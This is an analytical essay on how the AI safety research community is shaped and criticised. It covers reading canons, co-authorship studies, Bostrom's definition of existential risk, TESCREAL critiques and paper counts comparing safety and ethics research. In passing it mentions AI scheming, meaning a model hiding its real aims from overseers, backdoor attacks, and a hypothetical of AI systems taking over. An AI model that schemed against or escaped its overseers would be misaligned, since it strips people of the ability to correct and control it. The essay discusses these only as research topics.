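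A shared reading list is a gentler influence on what a community works on. Ahmed told Overthink that many members had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Transformer reports that others credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. These works give newcomers a vocabulary and an initial list of dangers. Every science has textbooks, so having a canon is not evidence against the field, but it becomes a problem when readers adopt its conclusions without following the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some newcomers leave a discussion confused but convinced. In partial defence, it adds that people may do useful work without fully understanding why the problem matters.

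Researchers post drafts and half-formed ideas on web forums, where they get criticism, often within hours, and build reputations. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment for a living is not enough. The rule keeps discussion at a high level, but existing members decide what counts as good work, and a specialist in labour law or public health may never think of applying.

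Forecasters estimate when AI will reach some ability or cause some harm, and researchers use these dates to decide what is worth starting. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Early dates also give researchers a reason not to start fieldwork, long surveys or doctoral research, whatever the subject.

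Combining many forecasts usually makes them more accurate because individual errors partly cancel out, but they cancel much less if the forecasters have all read the same books. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n equally good forecasts is only as accurate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 forecasters and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the average is only as accurate as about two independent forecasts. Forecasters have a reason to correct themselves when a dated prediction can turn out wrong in public, but a prediction of extinction gives them no such chance.

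Prize competitions let a sponsor get answers from people outside its usual circle, since anyone can enter. This could widen a field if the question were open and the judges had varied backgrounds, but if the question were narrow and the judges like-minded, the competition would reward newcomers for learning to think like the sponsor.

Publication is the last filter, and much of the community avoids traditional venues. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. On the question of influence, the first answer is the most worrying, because a researcher who hears only from collaborators will seldom learn that another field has a better question.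 The defence for avoiding these venues is that peer review takes months and often works badly. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

AI companies also put pressure on what their researchers study, whatever the researchers' backgrounds. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared.

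### Who writes papers with whom

If these channels keep communities apart, the separation should be visible in who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for it in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was neither, which left 6,442. Of these, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

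Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people on the same side, which was 83.1%. They report that this is well above chance but don't give the chance value, so we have to estimate it from their other figures. Counting two ends per link, the percentages they report for each side imply that safety authors hold about 55.3% of the ends and ethics authors 44.7%. If links formed at random, about 51% (0.553² + 0.447²) would join people on the same side. Links between the two sides therefore make up about 17% of the total, compared with about 49% under random mixing.

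Some of that gap comes from how authors were labelled. An author's label depends on the terms in all of that person's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they would tend to get the same label even if they chose their topics at random. Also, 51% of authors with two or more papers matched terms from both lists, which is evidence against two fully separate camps, although a single keyword is enough to put someone in this mixed group.

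| Measure | Observed | With random mixing or labels |
|---|---|---|
| Links between authors on the same side | 83.1% | About 51% |
| Safety–ethics chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The middle row is about the claim that a handful of people connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of them ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (In their abstract they write 5% of papers, but in their results they rank authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure barely fell. When they rewired the links but kept each person's number of co-authors the same, it was still 77.0%. Most of this concentration would be expected in any network with a few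 very prolific authors.

The distances between researchers suggest that safety and ethics researchers are modestly separated. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, a smaller share than if the labels were assigned at random. However, such chains connect slightly fewer pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

The network contains no information about gender, race or moral views, so it can't be used to explain why people work together. Its "safety" side also differs from the existential-risk community, since it would include a method for stopping a chatbot from producing harmful text but not a forum post about extinction. Specialists in any two subjects write fewer papers together than random mixing would predict, so a comparison with another pair, such as image recognition and translation, would help to show whether this gap is unusual. Roytburg and Miller have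 released their code and data, so others could build on their work. For now, the study supports only the limited conclusion that safety researchers have fewer chances than they might to pick up a problem from a colleague in ethics.

### Did the priority come first?

All this evidence is also compatible with the opposite order of events. People may join the field because they already fear extinction from AI. The field's priorities would then influence who joins, and it would be unsurprising that members agree about extinction.

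Some evidence suggests that persuasion often came before membership. Many prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings helped them decide to enter the field. Ahmed told Overthink that after the release of ChatGPT, many sceptics on the edges of the community suddenly became very concerned. They were reacting to a new technology that anyone could try. On this account, the gender balance that the community seems to have inherited from computing need not have affected its agenda at all.

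The two explanations can both be true. A few founders choose a problem and write about it, their writing attracts people who find it convincing, and some of those people become the mentors and grantmakers who choose the next group. Each newcomer arrives with the priority already formed, but the founders' background may still have affected which problem they chose. To separate selection from influence, a researcher could follow applicants who narrowly won a fellowship place and those who narrowly missed one. If both groups had the same priorities several years later, the fellowship would have done little to shape those priorities.

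Self-selection is a weaker explanation for what people do after they join. Most of the people who rushed into mechanistic interpretability were already worried about advanced AI, so that worry can't explain why they chose this topic over others. Mentors, grants and the example of colleagues are more likely causes. These influences can also change while the membership stays the same. Google DeepMind, for example, has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

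## Whose idea of a good future is built into the definition of existential risk?

The field's founders chose a definition of existential risk as well as a first list of dangers, and most later writers have kept that definition in some form. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom arrived at this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. In this scheme, an existential risk is both global and terminal, whereas genocide is terminal but local, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable.

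In 2013 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes, which roughly match four he described in 2002. The 2013 classes depend on the idea of technological maturity, meaning the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that any technology could give. The examples in the table come from the 2002 paper.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Intelligent life dies out before technological maturity | A badly programmed superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculating device |
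| Permanent stagnation | People survive but never reach maturity | A religious or ecological world government halts progress for good |
| Flawed realisation | Civilisation reaches maturity in a form that wastes most of its promise | The first superintelligence serves the values of a few owners |
| Subsequent ruination | Civilisation reaches maturity and later loses what made it valuable | Evolution slowly wears away the things people care about |

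The third example resembles the charge critics now bring against the field. In 2002, Bostrom already worried that the future might reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers" of a superintelligence.

Anyone can apply the first class by counting survivors, though Bostrom noted that even this assumes being alive is not worse than being dead. The other three require a view of what a good future contains. Bostrom acknowledged this for flawed realisation, but added that some outcomes would count as flawed on most reasonable views. He also considered the view that a desirable future has to include most of the people alive today. On that view, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world would be an existential disaster if it came eighty years from now, because nearly all of them would have died first. On another view, the delay would hardly matter. Bostrom left open which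 view is right, but a government considering a very long pause in AI development would have to decide.

### Ranking three risks

Suppose a foundation has to choose which of three risks to work on. Risk X is a 1% chance of human extinction. Risk Y is a 20% chance of a collapse that kills 3 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, after which civilisation recovers. Risk Z is a 30% chance that the world settles into a lasting, contented way of life that never expands. Suppose also that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, as in the longtermist calculation described earlier, and that Z would prevent nearly all of them from existing.

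| Risk | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million | 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁴ |
| Y | 0.2 × 3 billion = 600 million | Very small by comparison |
| Z | None | About 0.3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁵ |

The order is Y, X, Z when ranked by present deaths and Z, X, Y when ranked by future lives. Y would stay last in the second ranking even if recovery were slow. If the collapse cut births by 100 million a year for a thousand years, the expected loss would be 2 × 10¹⁰ lives, a five-thousandth of the loss from X. Someone who cares only that humanity survives, whatever its numbers, would put X first and might ignore the other two. People who agree on every probability here could therefore still disagree about where the money should go.

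Under Bostrom's definition, X and Z are existential risks and Y is not, though he said that an endurable disaster may still be extremely serious. He also thought stagnation much less likely than extinction and advised against letting it dominate people's thinking. In 2002, he put risks like Z near the bottom of his list because he judged them less likely, so a researcher who thought stagnation likely would not have that reason to rank them so low.

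The assumption that Z forfeits nearly everything also depends on how long Z lasts and which estimate of the future population it is compared with. The figure of 10¹⁶ is for a humanity that never leaves Earth. A contented world with 100 million births a year would reach that number in 100 million years and forfeit nothing. If it lasted a million years, about three times as long as our species has existed so far, it would contain 10¹⁴ people and forfeit 99% of the total. But Cremer and Kemp also cite Bostrom's estimate that our descendants could run 10³⁸ simulated people per century if they colonised the surrounding galaxies, and compared with that, any future on Earth forfeits almost everything.

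The inhabitants of Z would presumably disagree. Bostrom explained "terminal" partly in terms of people's potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to", and the people of Z already live that sort of life. By that explanation Z is not a catastrophe, though it clearly fits his class of permanent stagnation.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp argue that three beliefs usually fill in the missing account of potential. Transhumanism holds that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human, for instance as modified people or digital minds with longer and happier lives. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so creating an extra happy person is good in the same way as making an existing person happier. A strong form of longtermism holds that expected effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do. Cremer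 and Kemp call the combination the techno-utopian approach.

Together these beliefs explain why someone would rank Z first. Transhumanists think the lives that never come to exist would have been better than ours. Total utilitarians count the absence of those lives as a loss, even though nobody is there to experience it, and strong longtermists hold that this loss can outweigh the needs of people alive today.

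Cremer and Kemp find the approach in most of the field's best-known books, but they describe it as an ideal type, a pure version that individual authors may depart from. This is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it means that readers cannot tell from the books how many people in the field hold all three beliefs.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the public does not share these views is suggestive but limited. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group because utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90% from men, with a median age in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp also expect many people to reject the idea that a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress would be the same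 kind of disaster as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Philosophers' views may differ from the public's, though, and an association's membership list is a poor guide to how many people would take a pill that doubled a healthy lifespan. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody has measured how many people would accept the premises of transhumanism. They also cite research in which support for adding future people depended on the context. Still, probably few people hold all three beliefs. If a fifth of the population accepted each belief and the three were unrelated, 0.2³, or fewer than one person in a hundred, would accept them all. The beliefs tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but it could not exceed the share who accept the least popular of the three.

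An unpopular moral theory can be true, but Cremer and Kemp point out that every theory has some implications that seem wrong to most people, so a field that relies on one theory may recommend something terrible without noticing. Some philosophers in the field try to guard against this by weighting each theory by how confident they are in it. Cremer and Kemp reply that total utilitarianism still tends to determine the result once the imagined population is large enough. Suppose a donor is 99% confident that only people alive today count, and 1% confident in total utilitarianism. Weighted by confidence, saving all 8.3 billion living people scores about 8.2 × 10⁹ on the first theory, while securing 10¹⁶ future lives scores 10¹⁴ on the second, roughly 12,000 times as much. This assumes that a life counts for the same amount in both theories, and philosophers disagree about whether theories can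 be compared this way.

Cremer and Kemp's next reason is that the values distort the study of risk itself. To separate existential catastrophes from lesser ones, a researcher has to know whether civilisation would recover, but economists struggle to forecast growth even a year ahead. Y was easy to classify only because its description included a recovery. They add that searching for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers such as AI over climate change, which would do much of its damage by making other crises worse. The incidents of 2026 have since given researchers more evidence about AI, but not about the later steps to extinction.

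The definition also confuses the public. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, but journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. A reader who would be quite happy to live in Z may therefore think the figure is only the chance that everyone dies.

### Can a field with unusual values serve everyone?

Researchers in a specialised field can hold unusual values without harming anybody. Astronomers who track asteroids probably care more about space than most taxpayers do, but their catalogue of dangerous orbits is just as useful to people who find space dull. Likewise, anyone can use a sound estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, whatever they think of digital minds. This defence works fairly well for research on extinction, but not for research on stagnation or flawed realisation, where the researchers' values determine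 which futures count as existential catastrophes.

Cremer and Kemp would therefore have some scholars study how global catastrophes and extinction could happen, and others study the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. The public would help decide which risks are worth running. Cremer and Kemp accept that even risk analysis always involves some values, so the split could not be perfect. But it would let a reader accept a finding about engineered viruses without also accepting a theory about how many people ought to exist.

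Ord tries to solve the problem within the definition. He describes existential risks as threats to "humanity's longterm potential", by which he means all the futures open to us. He suggests that humanity should first reduce the risks to a low level and then take its time deciding what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that the choice has to come first, because some futures exclude others. A permanent ban on digital minds would rule out a civilisation of them, and allowing such minds might rule out one run by humans, so a policy of keeping every option open gives no guidance. They also suspect that Ord falls back on his own preferences. The last chapter of *The Precipice* writes admiringly about settling space, and the book counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe but doesn't explain why our potential requires agriculture.

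Ord's case is stronger on extinction itself. He argues that several moral traditions condemn it, for example because we have obligations to other generations or because a civilisation should show virtues such as prudence. Cremer and Kemp accept this but deny that it supports strong longtermism.

The disagreement affects how the three risks rank. If extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths and suffering it involves, X still ranks below Y. A duty to hand on what earlier generations built might lift X above Y, but it gives no obvious reason to rank Z first. Wide agreement that extinction is terrible therefore justifies serious work on preventing it, but not multiplying its importance by the number of people who might one day exist.

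### TESCREAL and the descent from eugenics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that these values go much further back, to eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity by influencing who has children. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they use one acronym for seven overlapping movements that, in their view, descend from it: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were early transhumanists who wanted to overcome ageing and other human limits. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world, and modern cosmists hope to use such technologies to spread through space. The rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong. Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of ideas drives the race to build human-level AI.

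Parts of this lineage are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Beard and Torres cover the later part in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, which distinguishes three waves of existential-risk research. The first was openly transhumanist and techno-utopian, and the second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism. Torres is an author of both histories, so the second doesn't independently support the first, but Bostrom's early papers do support the claim that the field began as transhumanist.

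A claim about what a worldview contains now needs different evidence from a claim about its origins. Torres has described TESCREAL as a name for the Silicon Valley worldview that also shows where it came from, and using one label for both makes it easy to infer one from the other. The history of statistics shows why that inference is unreliable. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity, and the eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher built much of the modern subject. A researcher who uses correlation to show that hiring software discriminates against women relies on their methods but rejects their aims. A field's origins can suggest what to look for in it, such as a habit of ranking people by inherited intelligence, but cannot show that the habit is still there.

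Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among the possible causes of stagnation, meaning the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children until humanity becomes less intelligent. This is a classic eugenic worry, and its presence in the field's founding paper supports Gebru and Torres. But Bostrom argues that it hardly matters, because measured IQ scores have risen, parents may soon be able to choose genes for their children, and evolution is too slow to make a difference before other developments overtake it. Leaving the choice to parents is also very different from forced sterilisation, though one may still object to the idea that some genes make for better children. The passage is not evidence of what someone who joined the field in 2026 believes.

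Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, makes an argument about the content of the field's ideas that does not depend on the eugenic history. In this account, the early transhumanists wanted to use advanced technology to build a vast posthuman civilisation, but realised that it might also destroy humanity. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoria on whole fields of research. According to Torres, Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because giving up the technology would also mean giving up the utopia. AI safety began as an attempt to make superintelligence deliver that utopia. Because posthumans would take over from people in that future, Torres calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist".

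Bostrom's wording gives this claim some support. He defined existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would continue even if happy machines replaced every human being. But the claim is about the field's founders, and a researcher today can work on misalignment without wanting posthumans to exist. Torres limits the claim to the field "as traditionally conceived", which excludes people who joined because ChatGPT alarmed them.

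Even researchers with no interest in utopia have to decide whose intentions an AI should follow. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* for treating human interests as universal and free of conflict. This is too harsh, because Russell discusses how a machine should weigh different people's preferences. But Grba is right that humans do not all want the same thing. A superintelligence that obeyed one company would be aligned with that company's owners, and depending on what they wanted, the result could be one of Bostrom's flawed realisations.

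### Peoples whose worlds have already ended

Bostrom's example of a local terminal risk is genocide, which he says annihilated several "Indian nations". He wrote that even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy* (Schuster and Woods, 2021) calls this callous and accuses Bostrom of setting the bar for an existential risk needlessly high.

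Bostrom had a practical reason for putting disasters without survivors in a separate category. People learned to live with earthquakes and epidemics partly by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Separating these disasters need not imply that others are unimportant.

Schuster and Woods make a better argument in Bostrom's own terms. People who commit genocide try to eliminate some ways of being human for good. If humanity's potential includes the variety of its ways of living, a successful genocide permanently reduces that potential, although the loss may not be drastic enough to meet Bostrom's definition. Other people's descendants can eventually make up the loss if potential is instead a total of well-being. The definition gives no way to choose between these two accounts.

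The choice also affects which subjects look neglected, which matters to effective altruists deciding where to give. Bostrom once complained that the Scopus database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They argue that existential-risk scholars had overlooked a large body of work on how people destroy one another and how to prevent it.

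The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte writes, in a passage that Schuster and Woods quote, that Indigenous peoples "have endured already" many of the hardships that others dread from climate change, including the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and the breaking up of their cultures. Elsewhere he describes some Indigenous people as living in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. On this view, people have already survived the end of a world, and they know things that researchers who focus on an unprecedented future are likely to miss.

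Whyte's account also reveals a gap in the description of Y, which doesn't specify whose civilisation recovers. The world's population grew to many times its earlier size after the colonisation of the Americas, but many of the peoples and languages destroyed in it never recovered. A planner who took this seriously would ask who was likely to be among the 3 billion dead, and would hesitate to call the outcome endurable.

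In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020), Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argue that popular visions of apocalypse often mistake the end of a white, Western-dominated order for the end of everything. They contrast these visions with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous writers and other writers of colour, in which life beyond that order is worth having. Their criticism is strong against fears of stagnation or the loss of "civilisation", but much weaker against fears of extinction, which would also end every future those writers imagine. It also doesn't help anyone estimate how likely AI is to cause any of these outcomes.

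### An attack on utilitarians from inside the field

In September 2026, Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety criticized the field's utilitarians in *Suicidal Compassion*. He argues that if only total well-being matters and AIs can be happy, a universe full of blissful AIs may look better than one in which humans stay in charge. He accepts that perhaps none of the influential utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction, but he fears that they would accept a risk of it. For example, if voters chose to keep AI systems under permanent human control, staff who believed that AIs would govern better might release systems capable of taking over, even though they could not be sure that people would survive.

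Hendrycks's concern is almost the reverse of the usual charge. Crawford suspected that a few wealthy men exaggerated the danger of extinction because of their social position, while Hendrycks thinks an unusual moral theory makes some people too relaxed about it. Both could be right about different people. A total utilitarian may even have both attitudes, dreading the loss of all future minds but caring much less whether those minds are human.

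It is uncertain how many people in the AI industry would accept AI replacing humanity. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% or so because AI would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, which are weaker evidence than a survey. Krueger also told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, but the testimony does not establish how many.

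Hendrycks also notes that many people who shape AI systems' values have roots in effective altruism. Those roots are weak evidence of what they believe, for the same reason that descent from eugenics is. Users discussing the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, on an effective altruism forum, objected that the movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. One pointed out that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. The same user accused Hendrycks of rejecting impartial concern for everyone merely because he disliked its conclusions, and remarked that slave owners would have disliked them too.

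As a replacement, Hendrycks recommends Eigenism, a theory on which people should give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to. He thinks this matches common sense, since parents care more for their own children than for strangers. A commenter on the forum replied that, in the paper setting out the theory, a family dog has about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. According to the same commenter, Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism. But critics who say the field neglects people far from San Francisco are unlikely to welcome a theory that gives people less weight because they are distant.

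## Which harms does AI safety research study, and does it crowd out the others?

Published papers are better evidence of how a field's researchers spend their time than essays by its founders. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They identified 2,182 safety papers, none of which named a Black community in its abstract.

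### Counting the papers

Silva and Oduro take their theory from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter. In a 2003 essay, Wynter argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, as if he represented all humans. She calls this figure "Man" and the mistake his "overrepresentation". Other people, above all Black and Indigenous people, then appear less than fully human, which in her view helped to justify slavery and colonialism. If Wynter is right, people will see dangers to Man as dangers to humanity but dangers to Black people as a minority's problem. Silva and Oduro see this pattern in AI safety, where researchers describe an AI's possible escape from control as a catastrophe but the harm AI already does to Black people as bias.

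Theories of this kind are often hard to test, so Silva and Oduro said what would count against theirs. They predicted that research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety papers appear, and they would have been wrong if it had grown there alongside safety research. They also predicted that safety researchers would measure models and seldom study the people affected, and that researchers would describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure had caused it.

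The papers date from 2020 to 2025 and come from four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into ethics, safety, reliability and everything else. It put unclear cases under ethics or safety, which produced 8,374 candidates. A second model reviewed the candidates, removed those in which ethics or safety was a side issue, and recorded the methods and harms mentioned in the rest. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

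Silva and Oduro checked these labels by having an unrelated model repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as a candidate 98% of the time, and almost always on whether an abstract named Black communities. They agreed less reliably on which candidates to remove, so the totals are less certain than the findings on race. One of the researchers also judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's own labels on 96. Nobody checked for mistakes that both models made.

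Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. In 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers, which had risen from 318 to 1,213. The two kinds of paper differed greatly in what they studied and how.

| Share of abstracts that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
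| Analyse a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Report a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Across both classes, 254 papers focus on race. Only three of those 254 use safety terms to describe racial harm, and more than half appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Silva and Oduro conclude that all three expectations hold.

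### Why race is missing from the safety papers

Part of the result follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to put papers on social bias under ethics unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, for instance in a test of a chatbot's guardrails. The model would therefore have labeled most papers on racist chatbots as ethics before anyone counted how many safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of the pattern is true by construction, and they rely on three measures that they consider independent of the labels. Two of them, where a paper appeared and what vocabulary its abstract uses, are independent. But the third, the number of safety papers that mention race, depends on which papers count as safety.

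The measure of harm to people has a similar weakness. The model did not count a mention of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could go uncounted. But papers were classified as ethics because they dealt with harm to people and groups. These definitions alone would produce a large gap between the two fields, regardless of what their researchers cared about.

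Few ethics or safety papers name Black communities. Only 77 ethics papers do, and at the same rate about 40 safety papers would. But an abstract that doesn't mention harm to people has little reason to name a group, and only 246 safety abstracts mention such harm. If all 77 ethics papers were among the 3,286 that mention harm to people, the rate would be 2.3%, or about six of the 246 safety papers. Chance is unlikely to explain finding none when about six are expected, though the rule about social bias easily could. The method also misses anything that appears only in the body of a paper, such as a table of results for speakers of African American English.

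Two groups of specialists may also simply have divided the work, as heart surgeons and dermatologists do, without either group thinking the people the other helps are less human. This explanation is simpler than Wynter's theory, and under either one we would expect safety abstracts to rarely mention race. But we would expect different responses when a safety measure itself hurts Black people. Under a sensible division of labour, the people who built the measure would treat this harm as a defect in their own work.

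Silva and Oduro's best evidence concerns such cases. Several papers found that toxic-language filters, and in one case alignment training, harm speakers of African American English or other minority users. All of these papers present the harm as an ethics problem. None of the 91 safety papers that evaluate harmful or untrustworthy output deals substantially with race, although that category includes biased output by definition. This is a gap in the research, but it doesn't show that the researchers share the view of humanity that Wynter describes.

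Research can serve some people worse than others without mentioning any group. For decades, car makers tested seat belts mainly on dummies the size of an average man, which left women less well protected even if the test reports never mentioned men. Testing a safeguard on different people can detect this kind of problem, but counting the groups named in abstracts can't.

### How much of the research concerns extinction?

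The same count weakens critics' claim that speculation about extinction dominates AI safety research. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3% of the safety total, on the four subjects closest to the catastrophes the field is known for. Fourteen were about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Eleven tested models for dangerous capabilities, two were about controlling an AI that might be working against its users, and one was about biological weapons.

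Three other subjects made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers want). All three are useful for ordinary chatbots. The most theoretical subject, the mathematics of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of papers on it rose from about six to about eight, while hundreds of others were about chatbots.

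Researchers may study the inside of a neural network because they fear extinction without saying so in the abstract. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work on dangerous capabilities. Their count therefore can't show how many people in the field worry about extinction. It does suggest that, at the major conferences, this worry has mostly led to research on the models people already use.

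### Who decides what counts as safety?

Estimates of how much safety research exists depend heavily on who classifies the papers. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose study of co-authors used a broader definition of safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27% as safety, and put 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning.

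Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because AI companies use a very similar one in their safety frameworks, which are published promises about what a company will do if one of its models proves dangerous. The company names certain capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model crosses the threshold for one of these capabilities, the company promises to add safeguards.

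According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for discrimination. A company's safeguards may therefore apply to a model that could help a hacker but not to one that consistently ranks Black job applicants lower. They mention two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, covers harm from non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

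One argument for leaving discrimination out of these frameworks is that thresholds work best for dangers that a model either can or cannot cause, especially when a single failure might be irreversible. Discrimination is a matter of degree, existing models already show some of it, and many countries have laws against it. But NVIDIA and Cohere include it in their frameworks, so the other companies chose to leave it out. Silva and Oduro also object that companies wrote the frameworks internally, without consulting the communities their models affect.

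In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. This definition is broader than the two they compare it with. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. The other makes it a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude, for example, philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

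Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a definition of AI safety should explain what the field's central projects have in common and help to reduce harm. They argue that much of the central work has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model gives out bomb-making instructions for the same reason that it produces hate speech, because both were in its training text. They also argue that if the field covers only catastrophes, funders will give other projects lower priority before anyone has compared their merits.

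A defender of the narrow definition might fear that catastrophes would get less attention under a broader one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this would happen only if work on catastrophes prevented less harm than the alternatives, in which case it should get less attention. They suspect that it does prevent less. But the research community they imagine ranks every project by how much harm it would prevent, so it is bound to do better than one that ignores some projects. Adopting their definition would not make real funders rank projects well. Some companies might even welcome it, since they could report a fall in rude replies as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry instead that the narrow definition could let developers talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation now.

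Their definition would not satisfy every critic either. They accept that it excludes much research on power and legitimacy, because who is entitled to control a technology is a different question from how to make it less harmful.

### What the two fields have in common

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. It included preprints from 35 safety laboratories and researchers, so it captured some of the work that Silva and Oduro left out. The comparison confirms that the fields differ much as critics describe. Only the ethics papers used words connected with racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition, or discussed involving affected people in a system's design. Catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden weakness in a model, appeared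 only in the safety papers.

AI safety and AI ethics research overlap more than the public dispute between them suggests. Both work on explaining what models do, flawed benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance, though often for different reasons. For example, a safety researcher may examine the inside of a model to predict how it will behave, while an ethics researcher is more likely to want an explanation for someone denied a loan by the model. Both fields also try to find out what people value and build those values into AI systems, so both face the question of whose values to use.

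AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers substantially connected the two fields, and 32 mainly attacked the other field (1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers). Among ethics papers, 75% never referred to safety, and 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics.

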